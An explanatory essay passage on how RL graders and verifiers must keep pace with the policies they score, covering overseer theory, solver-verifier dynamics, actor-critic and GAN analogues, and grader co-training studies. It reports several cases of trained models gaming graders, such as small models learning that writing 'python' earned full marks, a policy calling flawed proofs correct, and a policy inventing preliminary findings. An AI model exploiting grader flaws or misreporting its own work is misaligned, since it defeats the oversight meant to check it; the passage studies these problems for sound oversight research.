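The idea that a grader should be more capable than the policy owes a lot to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a series of essays about training agents with an *overseer*. The overseer is a person or system that evaluates each action and supplies the reward. Many actions have consequences that take years to appear, which is too long for training to wait, so the overseer has to predict them. The agent learns to do what the overseer predicts will go well. Christiano concluded that this in some sense limits the agent to the overseer's level. If the overseer is a person, reinforcement learning will produce only human-level reasoning about long-term consequences.

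Christiano also worried about security, because an agent that learns from evaluations may come to exploit mistakes in them. His main hope was that the overseer would be smarter than the agent and could see some of its reasoning.

But even a smarter overseer may miss an argument that the agent has found, because two reasoners working on the same problem don't explore the same ideas. Suppose the proof-writing model submits a single lemma as the first step towards proving a theorem. A grader that is better at mathematics may know a different proof and still be unable to tell whether this lemma leads to one. In an interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. Approving the design is risky, but rejecting everything that people can't follow rules out many good designs.

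Comparing the grader's ability with the policy's also leaves out the search that training does. A long run samples a huge number of attempts and reinforces whatever scores well, so it can find flaws that the policy couldn't have worked out by reasoning about the grader. The small models that Egashira and colleagues trained on sums didn't need to understand their grader to discover that "python" earned full marks.

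*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a more specific reason for wanting a capable overseer, which is that capability helps the overseer find out whether an output is actually good. A person who can see what is wrong with a transcript can fix the fault and try again, but if the system is smarter than the person, its faults may be too subtle to catch. A grader that can check outputs another way, such as a proof checker, doesn't need to be more capable than the policy.

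### A model with two rates of improvement

The claim about rates needs a theoretical model in which both the grader and the policy improve. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for language models that learn from their own best answers. In the paper's experiments, a language model writes 16 answers to each problem and scores them itself. A program discards the low-scoring answers and, of the rest, keeps the one with the highest length-adjusted probability under the model. The model then trains on these answers.

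The "solver" in this set-up is the model's ordinary answers, and the "verifier" is the answers it selects. Sun and colleagues measure both by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the answers, and treat lower uncertainty as higher capability. If $U_s$ is the solver's uncertainty and $U_v$ the verifier's, their model is

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E = k\,(U_s - U_v) - b.$$

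Both sides improve in proportion to $E$, which grows with the gap between them. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast each side responds, $k$ sets the overall speed, and the offset $b$ allows improvement to stop before the gap has closed. With a zero offset and $\alpha > \beta$, the gap shrinks exponentially and the solver ends at

$$U_s(\infty) = U_s(0) - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \beta}\,\big[U_s(0) - U_v(0)\big].$$

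Suppose the solver starts at 2, the verifier starts at 1 and $\alpha = 3$. The outcome then depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Solver ends at | Verifier ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Closes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Closes |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Closes |
| 2 | −1 (impossible) | −1 (impossible) | Closes |
| 3 | No limit | No limit | Stays at 1 |
| 4 | No limit | No limit | Widens |

If the verifier never improves, the solver catches up with it at 1 and stops. If the verifier improves a third as fast as the solver, they meet at 0.5, well beyond the verifier's starting point. Faster improvement in the verifier helps, but the solver still improves when the verifier improves more slowly than it does.

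Sun and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the last two rows extend the equations beyond their model. In those rows the gap never closes and improvement never ends. These results come closest to supporting the claim that the grader must improve faster than the policy, but even there it only needs to improve at an equal rate.

The equations also break down earlier than that. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, because no answer has a probability above 1. In this example, the solver's uncertainty reaches zero when $\beta$ is 1.5, which means the verifier improves half as fast as the solver. In general, this happens when $\beta/\alpha$ equals the verifier's starting uncertainty divided by the solver's. For any larger $\beta$, the equations must stop applying at some point during training.

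A positive offset makes the solver stop improving early. If $b/k$ is 0.25 and the verifier stays at 1, the solver stops at 1.25.

### How far to trust the model

Sun and colleagues trained three small Phi models and a small Llama model for ten epochs, mostly on maths problems. Phi-4-mini's training accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Exponential curves fitted its uncertainty well in all four settings, with an $R^2$ above 0.9.

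A good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, because many processes improve quickly and then level off, and an exponential with adjustable coefficients will fit most of them. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning that they fit the rates to the data rather than deriving them from how the network learns. The rates also depend on a model's earlier training. In a separate comparison of one-billion-parameter models, the fitted $\alpha$ was 146.3 for a model with only basic training and 16.0 for one that had already had reinforcement learning.

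Uncertainty is also a questionable measure of capability, since a model can become more certain of wrong answers. In most of the experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with correlations of −0.9 or stronger on most of the maths tests. But for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH the correlation was about +0.17, and in some runs accuracy and uncertainty fell together after several epochs. After eight epochs of training on GSM8K, Llama's selected answers became less accurate than its ordinary ones. The verifier had by then become less accurate than the solver, which the model of uncertainty doesn't capture.

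The equations also imply that a worse starting policy can end up better. If the verifier's starting uncertainty and $\beta$ both stay at 1 but the solver's starting uncertainty is 3 instead of 2, the solver ends at 0 instead of 0.5. This happens because the gap between them also drives the verifier's improvement, and a weaker solver widens that gap. It is hard to see why a verifier should learn more from judging a worse policy.

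Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, either in the first epoch, evenly throughout training, or in the eighth epoch. With these schedules, Phi-4-mini finished at 46.3%, 46.6% and 45.8% on MATH, and Llama at 53.5%, 52.7% and 51.3%. If the verifier had to stay ahead of the policy at every moment, the timing of the replacements should probably have mattered more. But the experiment supplied a stronger model's answers rather than better grading, so it is only indirect evidence about graders.

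### Actors, critics and step sizes

Mathematicians studied the relative speed of two learners long before language models. In *actor-critic* methods, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate of how much reward the policy will collect. The critic differs from a grader in the sense used so far because it only predicts the reward, which the environment supplies. A bad critic can make the policy's updates worse, but it doesn't change what counts as success.

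Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed actor-critic algorithms that run on two time scales, with the critic on the faster one. The ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's approaches zero, so the policy eventually changes slowly enough that the critic's estimates are almost up to date at every step. In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, they proved two convergence results for such algorithms.

These results assume a linear critic, which adds up chosen features with adjustable weights. Those features should cover a space that depends on how the actor is parameterised. Roughly, the critic has to represent the differences that matter for the changes the actor can make, but it can be wrong about other things. This condition is closer to the claim about telling current outputs apart than to the claim about rates of improvement.

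"Faster" also has a narrower meaning here, referring to how quickly the critic corrects its errors, whereas the claim about graders concerns how quickly they become more capable. Suppose each policy update moves the right value by 0.01. If the critic removes a tenth of its error at each step, the error settles at 0.1. If it removes half, the error settles at 0.02. In both cases, the critic's estimate then moves by 0.01 per step, exactly as fast as the right value. Correcting errors faster keeps the estimate closer to the right value, but the estimate doesn't have to move faster than that value does.

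Later work shows that even this kind of speed advantage isn't always necessary. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) reverses the time scales so that the critic is slower than the actor. The paper proves that the reversed algorithm converges when it stores a separate value for every case. In experiments, including some with neural networks, it performed about as well as the usual version. The usual order resembles policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it, while the reversed order resembles value iteration, which improves the value estimates step by step, always using the best policy they currently imply.

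Other researchers let the actor and the critic learn at comparable speeds. *Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic* (2022) describes this approach as more practical but harder to analyse, since separate time scales allow the actor and the critic to be analysed separately. *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (2020) also argues that a single time scale is closer to many practical algorithms, and that it converges faster because the actor can take larger steps.

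Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2022), in *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic*, explain what it costs to hold the actor back. With $T$ steps and a step size of $T^{-u}$, the standard bound on the remaining error is of order

$$\max\big(T^{-u},\; T^{-(1-u)}\big),$$

which is smallest at $u = 1/2$. After a million steps, that gives 0.001. Slowing the actor to $u = 0.6$ so that the critic can catch up gives about 0.004, four times as much (ignoring constants). A developer who slows a policy down for the sake of its grader may face a similar trade-off, though nobody has shown that the same formula applies to language models.

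### When a discriminator is too good

Generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method for producing realistic images, are a closer match in one respect, because one of their two networks acts as a grader. A *generator* produces images, and a *discriminator* estimates the probability $D$ that an image is real. As the two train together, the discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator gives a high $D$.

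In the original formulation, the generator minimises $\log(1-D)$. The discriminator computes $D$ from a raw score $s$, with $D = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the slope of the generator's objective is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log(1-D) = -D.$$

If the discriminator assigns an image a 50% probability of being real, $D$ is 0.5 and the slope has a size of 0.5. If it assigns a 99.9% probability that the image is fake, the slope has a size of 0.001, which is 500 times smaller. A discriminator that gets too far ahead of the generator can therefore leave it with almost nothing to learn from. Similarly, a strict grader that correctly fails all eight of a policy's proofs gives GRPO no signal.

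The problem comes from the scoring, not from the discriminator's skill as such. A common fix is to have the generator minimise $-\log D$ instead. Its slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score has size $1-D$, which stays close to 1 for an obvious fake. This doesn't help if the raw score hardly responds to small changes in the image. A later variant, the Wasserstein GAN, uses an unbounded score, and its usual recipe trains the discriminator five times per generator update. More discriminator training generally helps in that design.

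The comparison has limits. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel, whereas a language-model policy receives only a number for each attempt. Real and generated images also become harder to tell apart as the generator improves. If the generated images become indistinguishable from real ones, the best possible discriminator gives every image a 0.5 probability of being real. Its accuracy therefore falls to chance when training fully succeeds, and the run would fail a rule that the grader's measured accuracy must keep rising.

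### An exact checker that never improves

A proof checker applies the same rules throughout training, so its Youden's index stays at 1 however the policy changes. The policy can therefore keep learning from a checker that never improves, as AlphaProof did. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, developers need different problems or more attempts, not a better checker.

This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where a verifier that doesn't improve brings the solver to a halt. The explanation is that Sun and colleagues measure the verifier by the answers it selects, and the policy writes those answers. Suppose an exact checker picks a correct proof whenever there is one among 16 attempts. The success rate after selection is then the policy's pass@16:

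| Policy's success rate | Success rate after selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 51 points |
| 20% | 97% | 77 points |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 50 points |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 10 points |

As the policy's success rate rises from 5% to 20%, the share of selected proofs that are correct rises from 56% to 97%. By this measure, the "verifier" improves nearly three times as fast as the policy, although the grader hasn't changed. The measure combines the grader's skill with the policy's own progress, so someone who saw only the faster improvement could wrongly conclude that the grader had learned something.

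The gap can also close for reasons unrelated to skill at judging. Sun and colleagues found that self-training slightly lowered their models' pass@$k$ for large $k$, and they suggest that the answers had become less varied. If all 16 answers are the same, even a perfect checker can't select a better one.

### Teachers whose advice goes out of date

Other fixed sources of feedback do get worse as the policy improves. One example is *on-policy distillation*, in which the policy (the student) writes an answer and a second model (the teacher) gives its own probabilities for each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which gives the student far more information than a single score for the whole answer. Developers often combine distillation with GRPO, so that the student learns from the teacher and a reward at the same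 time.

*Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that transcribe text from images of pages. These models tend to correct spelling mistakes they should copy. The researchers therefore put deliberate misspellings into some pages and trained a two-billion-parameter student with GRPO. A program compared each transcription with the correct text and rewarded both overall similarity and the share of misspelled words the student copied exactly.

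They then tested what a frozen teacher would have advised at different stages of that training. The teacher could see the correct text. They counted a piece of advice as helpful if it would have made a correct token more likely or an incorrect one less likely, by more than 0.1 in probability, and as harmful if it would have done the reverse. On 1,000 test pages, for tokens in the misspelled words:

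| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words that the student copied correctly | 7.2% | 98.1% |
| Helpful signals per harmful signal | 12.57 | 0.114 |

By the end, the teacher would have given about nine harmful signals for every helpful one. Some of this decline is unavoidable. If the student already gives a correct token a probability of 0.95, no teacher can raise it by 0.1, so helpful signals become rare even if the teacher hasn't gotten worse.

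But the teacher's advice also got worse in absolute terms. Where the student had written the correct token, the teacher's own first choice was wrong 9.5% of the time at step 100 and 42.9% at step 300. This may be partly because the student had begun to get harder words right, but that can't easily explain the whole change, because the number of correct tokens rose by about 3,200 while teacher errors rose by about 4,800. The teacher probably also began to fail on words it had handled before. It has to continue from the student's text, which had changed too.

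The student in this analysis trained only on the comparison with the correct text, never on the teacher's advice, and went from 7.2% to 98.1%. Both sources of feedback were fixed, but the student could still learn from the comparison at a stage when the teacher's advice would mostly have misled it.

When Wang and colleagues did add the teacher to training, the results depended on how they used it. The table shows the share of corrupted words copied correctly on CHAOS-Bench, a harder test made from pages of academic papers.

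| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| GRPO with the teacher at constant strength | 55.5% | 41.7% |
| GRPO with less teacher influence where the student does well | 59.9% | 56.4% |

When the teacher's influence stayed constant, it helped one student and seriously harmed the other. Both students did best when that influence faded on pages they could already transcribe well.

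*RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The teacher was the same size as the student but could read written advice on how to do the tasks, which it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. With three-billion-parameter models, the teacher succeeded on 79.7% of tasks. The student reached 75.0% with GRPO alone, 82.8% with GRPO and the teacher throughout, and 93.8% when the researchers dropped the teacher at step 60. Dropping it at other times between steps 50 and 100 gave 89.0% to 91.4%. The best time to drop the teacher is uncertain, but every version that dropped it did better than the one that kept it.

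A short calculation by Yu and colleagues shows how useful advice can turn into an obstacle. Let $g$ be the direction in weight space that raises the expected reward fastest, and $h$ the direction that increases disagreement with the teacher fastest. A combined update moves the weights by $\eta(g - \lambda h)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the teacher's strength. For a small step, the expected reward changes by about

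$$\eta\,\big(\|g\|^2 - \lambda\, g \cdot h\big).$$

At first, getting better at the task also makes the student more like the teacher, so $g \cdot h$ is negative and the teacher speeds up learning. Once the student has learned what it can from the teacher, further improvement requires acting differently from the teacher, so $g \cdot h$ turns positive and the teacher slows learning down. If $\lambda\, g \cdot h$ exceeds $\|g\|^2$, the update lowers the expected reward. Yu and colleagues dropped the teacher once the student's disagreement with it had stopped shrinking and the student's success rate had reached 90% of the teacher's.

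A teacher of this kind differs from a grader because a student that followed its advice perfectly would become a copy of the teacher (without the written advice). For distillation, it is therefore nearly true that the teacher must be more capable than the student, at least in what the student is still learning. A score doesn't specify a model to copy, so a policy can keep improving as long as better outputs score higher. In ALFWorld, training against the environment's fixed test of task completion took the student 14 points past its teacher.

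### What the grader has to keep up with

The claim that survives these cases is that the grader must stay able to tell good from bad among the policy's current outputs. Whether this requires any improvement depends on how the policy's changes affect the grader. If $J$ is Youden's index on the current policy's outputs, $\pi$ is the policy and $\phi$ is the grader, then

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dt} \;+\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\cdot\frac{d\phi}{dt}.$$

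The first term is the effect of policy changes, and the second is the effect of grader updates. For an exact checker, the first term is zero and the second can be too. For a learned judge, the first term is often negative, and updates must offset it in a long enough run.

Suppose a judge starts with a $J$ of 0.7 and loses 0.05 every 100 training steps. After 500 steps, $J$ is still 0.45, so a short run may not need any updates to the judge. Without updates, $J$ reaches zero after 1,400 steps. Updates that restore 0.05 per 100 steps would keep $J$ at 0.7, but the judge would be no better on current outputs than it was at the start.

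The size of that loss doesn't measure how fast the policy is improving. A policy may get much better by making fewer mistakes in familiar kinds of proof, without making its proofs any harder to judge. Another policy may not improve at all, but drift towards a style of bogus argument that the judge usually accepts. $J$ can then collapse even if the judge is slowly improving, and so improving faster than the policy. Improving faster than the policy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the judge to keep $J$ from collapsing.

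The judge also has to improve at grading the policy's own outputs. Raychev and colleagues found that training with a more accurate version of a judge produced a worse policy, but they had measured that accuracy on human-written stories rather than the policy's.

A high $J$ is also not enough by itself, because an average can hide one kind of mistake that the grader always passes. Developers therefore need to compare the grader's scores on the policy's latest outputs, including its most common mistakes, with a more reliable judgment.

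## Training the grader alongside the policy

Comparing the grader's scores with a more reliable judgment reveals its mistakes, and the same comparisons can serve as training data for correcting them. Co-training means updating the grader during the policy's training, on outputs from the current policy. A typical loop has five steps:

1. Collect outputs from the current policy.
2. Find the ones that the grader is unsure about or probably gets wrong.
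3. Obtain labels for them from a more reliable source.
4. Update the grader on those labels, usually along with some older examples so that it doesn't forget them.
5. Resume training the policy against the updated grader.

The third step limits what the loop can achieve, because a grader retrained on its own verdicts gains no new information about quality. Developers have obtained new information from human experts, larger models, reference answers, outside checks and knowledge of how each answer was made.

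The second step is difficult because a grader can be confidently wrong. Suppose it gives borderline scores to 5% of proofs and confidently passes another 5% that use a bogus style of argument. Experts who see only the borderline proofs will never find the bogus style. They also need to see high-scoring proofs, especially of kinds that have recently become more common.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024), an early version of the loop, retrained the reward model on outputs from the trained policy and then trained the policy again. It used synthetic preference pairs instead of new human labels, and also trained the reward model to represent the new outputs better. These methods can adapt a grader to the policy's current outputs, but they add little evidence about which outputs are good.

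### Experts first, then repeated checking

DeepSeekMath-V2 began with expert knowledge, because Shao and colleagues used mathematicians' scores to train both the verifier and the model that checks its objections. They also rewarded the policy for judging its own work honestly. When Shao and colleagues asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore used the reward

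$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}},$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high only if the policy's own score is close to the verifier's and its stated reasons hold up. A worthless proof with an honest critique earns up to 0.24, while the same proof with a claim of perfection earns 0. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

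As the policy improved, it wrote proofs with errors that the verifier could miss in a single attempt. People labelled these proofs at first, with several machine analyses of each proof to point out possible problems. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses the proof many times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model checks several times whether the problem is real. The analysis counts if most of these checks confirm it.
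3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score. If no objection survives, the proof gets full marks. Otherwise the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

An example with made-up error rates shows why this can work. Suppose the verifier analyses each proof 64 times. Each analysis finds the flaw in a flawed proof 20% of the time, and raises a false objection to a sound proof 10% of the time. Each objection gets five checks, each wrong 20% of the time. Three confirmed objections are enough to mark a proof down. If all the errors are independent, more than 99.9% of flawed proofs get the right label. About 69% of sound proofs get full marks, 30% are sent to an expert or discarded, and fewer than 1% get a wrong label. Without the checks, 96% of sound proofs would collect three or more false objections.

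Training on these labels teaches the verifier to find in one attempt flaws that it previously found in one attempt out of five. The new information comes from extra computation, so it is limited to flaws the verifier can already find at least occasionally. If the verifier misses a flaw in all 64 analyses, the proof gets full marks, and the next update teaches the verifier to accept similar proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

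Human experts marked only some of the published results:

| Test | Result | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate competition | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
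| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | The system's own verifier |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rose as the policy revised its proofs | The system's own verifier |

The last two rows are weaker evidence, because the policy had been trained to score well with earlier versions of the same verifier. The competition results don't have that problem, but they come from a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs per problem, analysed each 64 times, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds before experts saw the top-scoring proof. Shao and colleagues also didn't train a policy against a fixed copy of the first verifier, so their results show that the whole system works but not how much the verifier updates contributed.

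### Asking people when the grader falls behind

Expert time is expensive, so *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFine, a system that automatically decides when to ask for it. Its main policy is an 8-billion-parameter model that takes camera images from a car, explains what matters in the scene and proposes an action. Claude Opus 5 scores the explanation and the action against a written rubric. A 2-billion-parameter model is trained to reproduce those scores because it takes 0.07 seconds per answer, while Opus takes about 21.

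Every 150 training steps, VeriFine also scores the policy with a second, fixed evaluator that compares its explanations with reference explanations checked by people. If $\Delta P$ is the latest change in the fixed evaluator's score and $\Delta R$ the change in the judge's, the system watches two quantities:

$$\text{average of the last four } \Delta P, \qquad |\Delta R - \Delta P|.$$

A small average means that progress has stalled. A large difference means that the judge's reward no longer tracks the fixed evaluator's score.

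The system then selects cases where the judge is uncertain or inconsistent, or where its verdict matters most, and experts score them. A software agent revises the rubric to fit those scores and tests each revision on older cases as well. Where disagreements remain, the experts can correct the judge, clarify the rubric or change their own scores. A separate group of annotators, who never saw the judge's scores, labelled the cases used for testing.

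The first small judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores on ordinary driving scenes, but at only 0.07 on hard scenes collected after the policy had improved. The second judge reached 0.74 on the hard scenes. The 0.07 probably exaggerates how far the first judge had fallen behind, because the researchers chose those scenes partly because the judge and people disagreed on them.

The effect on the policy is clearer. Zhou and colleagues trained a new policy from the same starting model with each judge, for the same number of steps, and scored the results with the fixed evaluator:

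| Judge | Policy's score, random training scenes | Policy's score, scenes chosen with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| First | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Third | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The column for random scenes isolates the judge's value as a source of reward. Training against the first judge left the policy slightly worse than it was before training, while training against the third raised its score by eight points. Choosing scenes well made up for much of the first judge's weakness. The fixed evaluator is itself a model, and its scores have a correlation of 0.82 with human scores, so they only approximate human judgment.

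In a robot navigation task, where the judge only selected examples for the policy to imitate, the policy's score rose from 68.1 to 77.6.

### Labels from a larger model

A larger model can supply labels more cheaply than people can. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues tested this on competition maths in *RLLM*, which also forms part of *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). They sampled 16 answers per problem from the starting policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and had gpt-oss-120b mark each one right or wrong. After balancing the two classes, they used 18,774 of these labels to train a 32-billion-parameter judge, which then stayed fixed while the policy trained. This is a minimal form of co-training, since the grader learns from the policy's outputs only once.

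To see whether it mattered whose answers the judge had learned from, they trained two more judges by the same recipe on answers from other models:

| Judge (32 billion parameters) | Policy's average on five maths competitions |
|---|---|
| No policy training | 35.2% |
| Untrained judge | 41.9% |
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 43.4% |
| Trained on a Llama model's answers | 41.1% |
| Trained on a stronger Qwen model's answers | 40.4% |

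The judges trained on other models' answers all got better at judging those answers, but policies trained with them did slightly worse than those trained with the untrained judge. This fits the earlier finding that a grader's accuracy on other models' outputs is a poor guide to how useful it is in training.

The differences are small, though, and depend heavily on one competition. On the 2024 Harvard–MIT tournament, the policy trained with the on-policy judge scored 33.3%, compared with 26.7% for the one trained with the untrained judge. Over the other four competitions, its average lead is only about 0.3 points.

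Whitehouse and colleagues also conclude that the judge must be much more capable than the policy. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on the policy's answers, its accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 56.9% (guessing would give 50%). The same training raised a 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 70.3% to 81.1%. The policy reached 38.8% with the small judge before its training and 37.8% afterwards.

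A judge doesn't have to be larger than the policy to improve it somewhat, since even an untrained judge of the policy's own size raised the policy's score by 3.6 points. Being larger does seem to help the judge learn from the labels, because a small model may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones however many labelled examples it sees.

### Reference answers as the only evidence

In many fields, good examples are easier to collect than reliable scores. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples as the only outside information. The judge is given a question and one answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is a reference rather than one the policy generated. That probability is the policy's reward. The judge trains on reference answers and the policy's latest answers, much as the discriminator in a generative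 adversarial network trains on real and generated images.

Suppose each question has one right answer, the policy gives it with probability $c$, and the judge sees equally many reference and generated answers. The best possible judge then gives

$$D(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+c}, \qquad D(\text{wrong}) = 0.$$

As the policy improves, the reward for a right answer falls from nearly 1 towards 0.5, but it always stays above the reward for a wrong one. If the policy is right a fraction $c$ of the time, the judge's accuracy at spotting the policy's work is $1 - c/2$, or 52.5% when the policy is right 95% of the time. A judge can therefore spot the policy's work only slightly more often than chance and still be a nearly perfect grader. Bou and colleagues saw this on multiplication problems, where the judge's accuracy approached 50% but its scores continued to track how close each answer was.

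They first tried three tasks where a program could check the answers, and used the program only for testing. The table gives the policy's final score on new problems, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Policy size | Trained with exact checks | Judge of the policy's size | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.6 billion | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4 billion) |
| Writing code to reach a target number | 1.7 billion | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32 billion) |
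| Working out a molecule's formula | 8 billion | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32 billion) |

On the coding task, smaller judges levelled off or got worse, and only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter judges came close to exact checks. The best judge was about 19 times the size of the policy. The runs with judges lasted longer than those with exact checks, so the table shows how well the method can perform, not which reward works better for the same amount of training.

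On the chemistry task, judges of both sizes beat the exact checks. A likely reason is that the judge gave different scores to different wrong answers, so groups in which every attempt failed could still produce an update. But training the policy to imitate the reference answers did better still, scoring 0.945. On multiplication, imitation scored only 0.005, because the references contained only final answers and the policy had to find the intermediate steps on its own.

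Bou and colleagues compared a co-trained judge with a frozen one on writing plausible research-paper abstracts, a task without a checker. All the reference abstracts were biomedical, but the policy's instructions didn't mention this. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to pick the real abstract from a pair and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a co-trained 14-billion-parameter judge, almost all the abstracts became biomedical and remained varied. The two judges also differed in size, training and scoring method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the judge.

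Finally, Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy to write abstracts for US medical research grants, with a 235-billion-parameter judge. Biomedical researchers who saw a real abstract next to a generated one mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training. But the reward measures resemblance to the references, which isn't the same as quality. Real grant abstracts often mention preliminary findings, so the policy learned to include them too. It had only a title to work from, so it must have invented them. They suggest giving both models real results in future.

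### A critic whose objections an outside check must confirm

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to name the one thing most likely to be wrong with an output, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that would break a program. An external validator, rather than the trained critic, decides the score by checking that one point. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

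An output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, so one confirmed fault is enough to fail it. If the validator makes no mistakes, every flawless output passes, and a flawed output passes only if the critic misses all its faults. Youden's index for the combined grader then equals the critic's chance of finding a real fault in a flawed output. The information about correctness comes from the validator, since the critic only selects what to check.

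Training the grader alongside the policy requires far fewer checks. For eight-sentence biographies, Wu and colleagues used a validator that compares claims with Wikipedia. With about 77,000 checks, the share of correct claims from their Qwen3-8B policy rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every claim in every biography took 439,000 checks and reached 86.7%.

When the critic was kept fixed, the share of its proposed programming tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Part of the fall could mean that the policy was making fewer errors, but the co-trained critic faced a better policy and still exposed errors more often. In the end, the policy trained with the co-trained critic solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 92.1% with the fixed critic, a modest difference of about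 two problems.

The biography results, with a smaller policy, show how misleading a single score can be:

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Co-trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Co-trained critic, random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

Training with the fixed critic produced the highest share of correct claims, partly because the policy learned to make fewer claims. Training with the co-trained critic produced more correct claims in total and a similar share. When the validator that supplied the critic's labels gave random answers, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training, even though the critic kept adapting.

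### Labels from how each answer was made

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a judge without people, reference answers or a validator. Their system has three models. A challenger writes tasks that the policy does badly on, the policy learns to answer them, and a judge scores the answers. The system trains the policy on the tasks where the judge's scores vary most, which helps keep the training signal from vanishing.

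The judge learns from pairs of answers whose order the researchers assume in advance:

- The policy's answer should beat the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the policy has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat the policy's answer in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues tested these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. Its choices matched the first kind of label 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. They matched the second kind 21.1% of the time at the start, more than half the time from the fourth round, and about 70–80% later. Splitting a task up helps only once the policy can solve the parts. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of label, so in the first round only about 55% of the labels it trained on matched Opus's choices.

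The labels don't come from the judge's scores, but the scores can still influence them because the policy learns to give answers that the judge scores highly. If the policy finds a trick that the judge overrates, the first kind of pair labels the trick as the better answer and reinforces the judge's mistake.

Over ten rounds, the co-trained judge still produced a better policy than a frozen one, starting from Qwen3-4B:

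| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Co-trained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The two runs stayed close for three rounds, then the run with the frozen judge levelled off. It still achieved 82% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Other language models scored the open-ended answers, so the difference on those tasks is less certain. With Llama-3.2-3B, which had already been instruction-tuned, the whole method added only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

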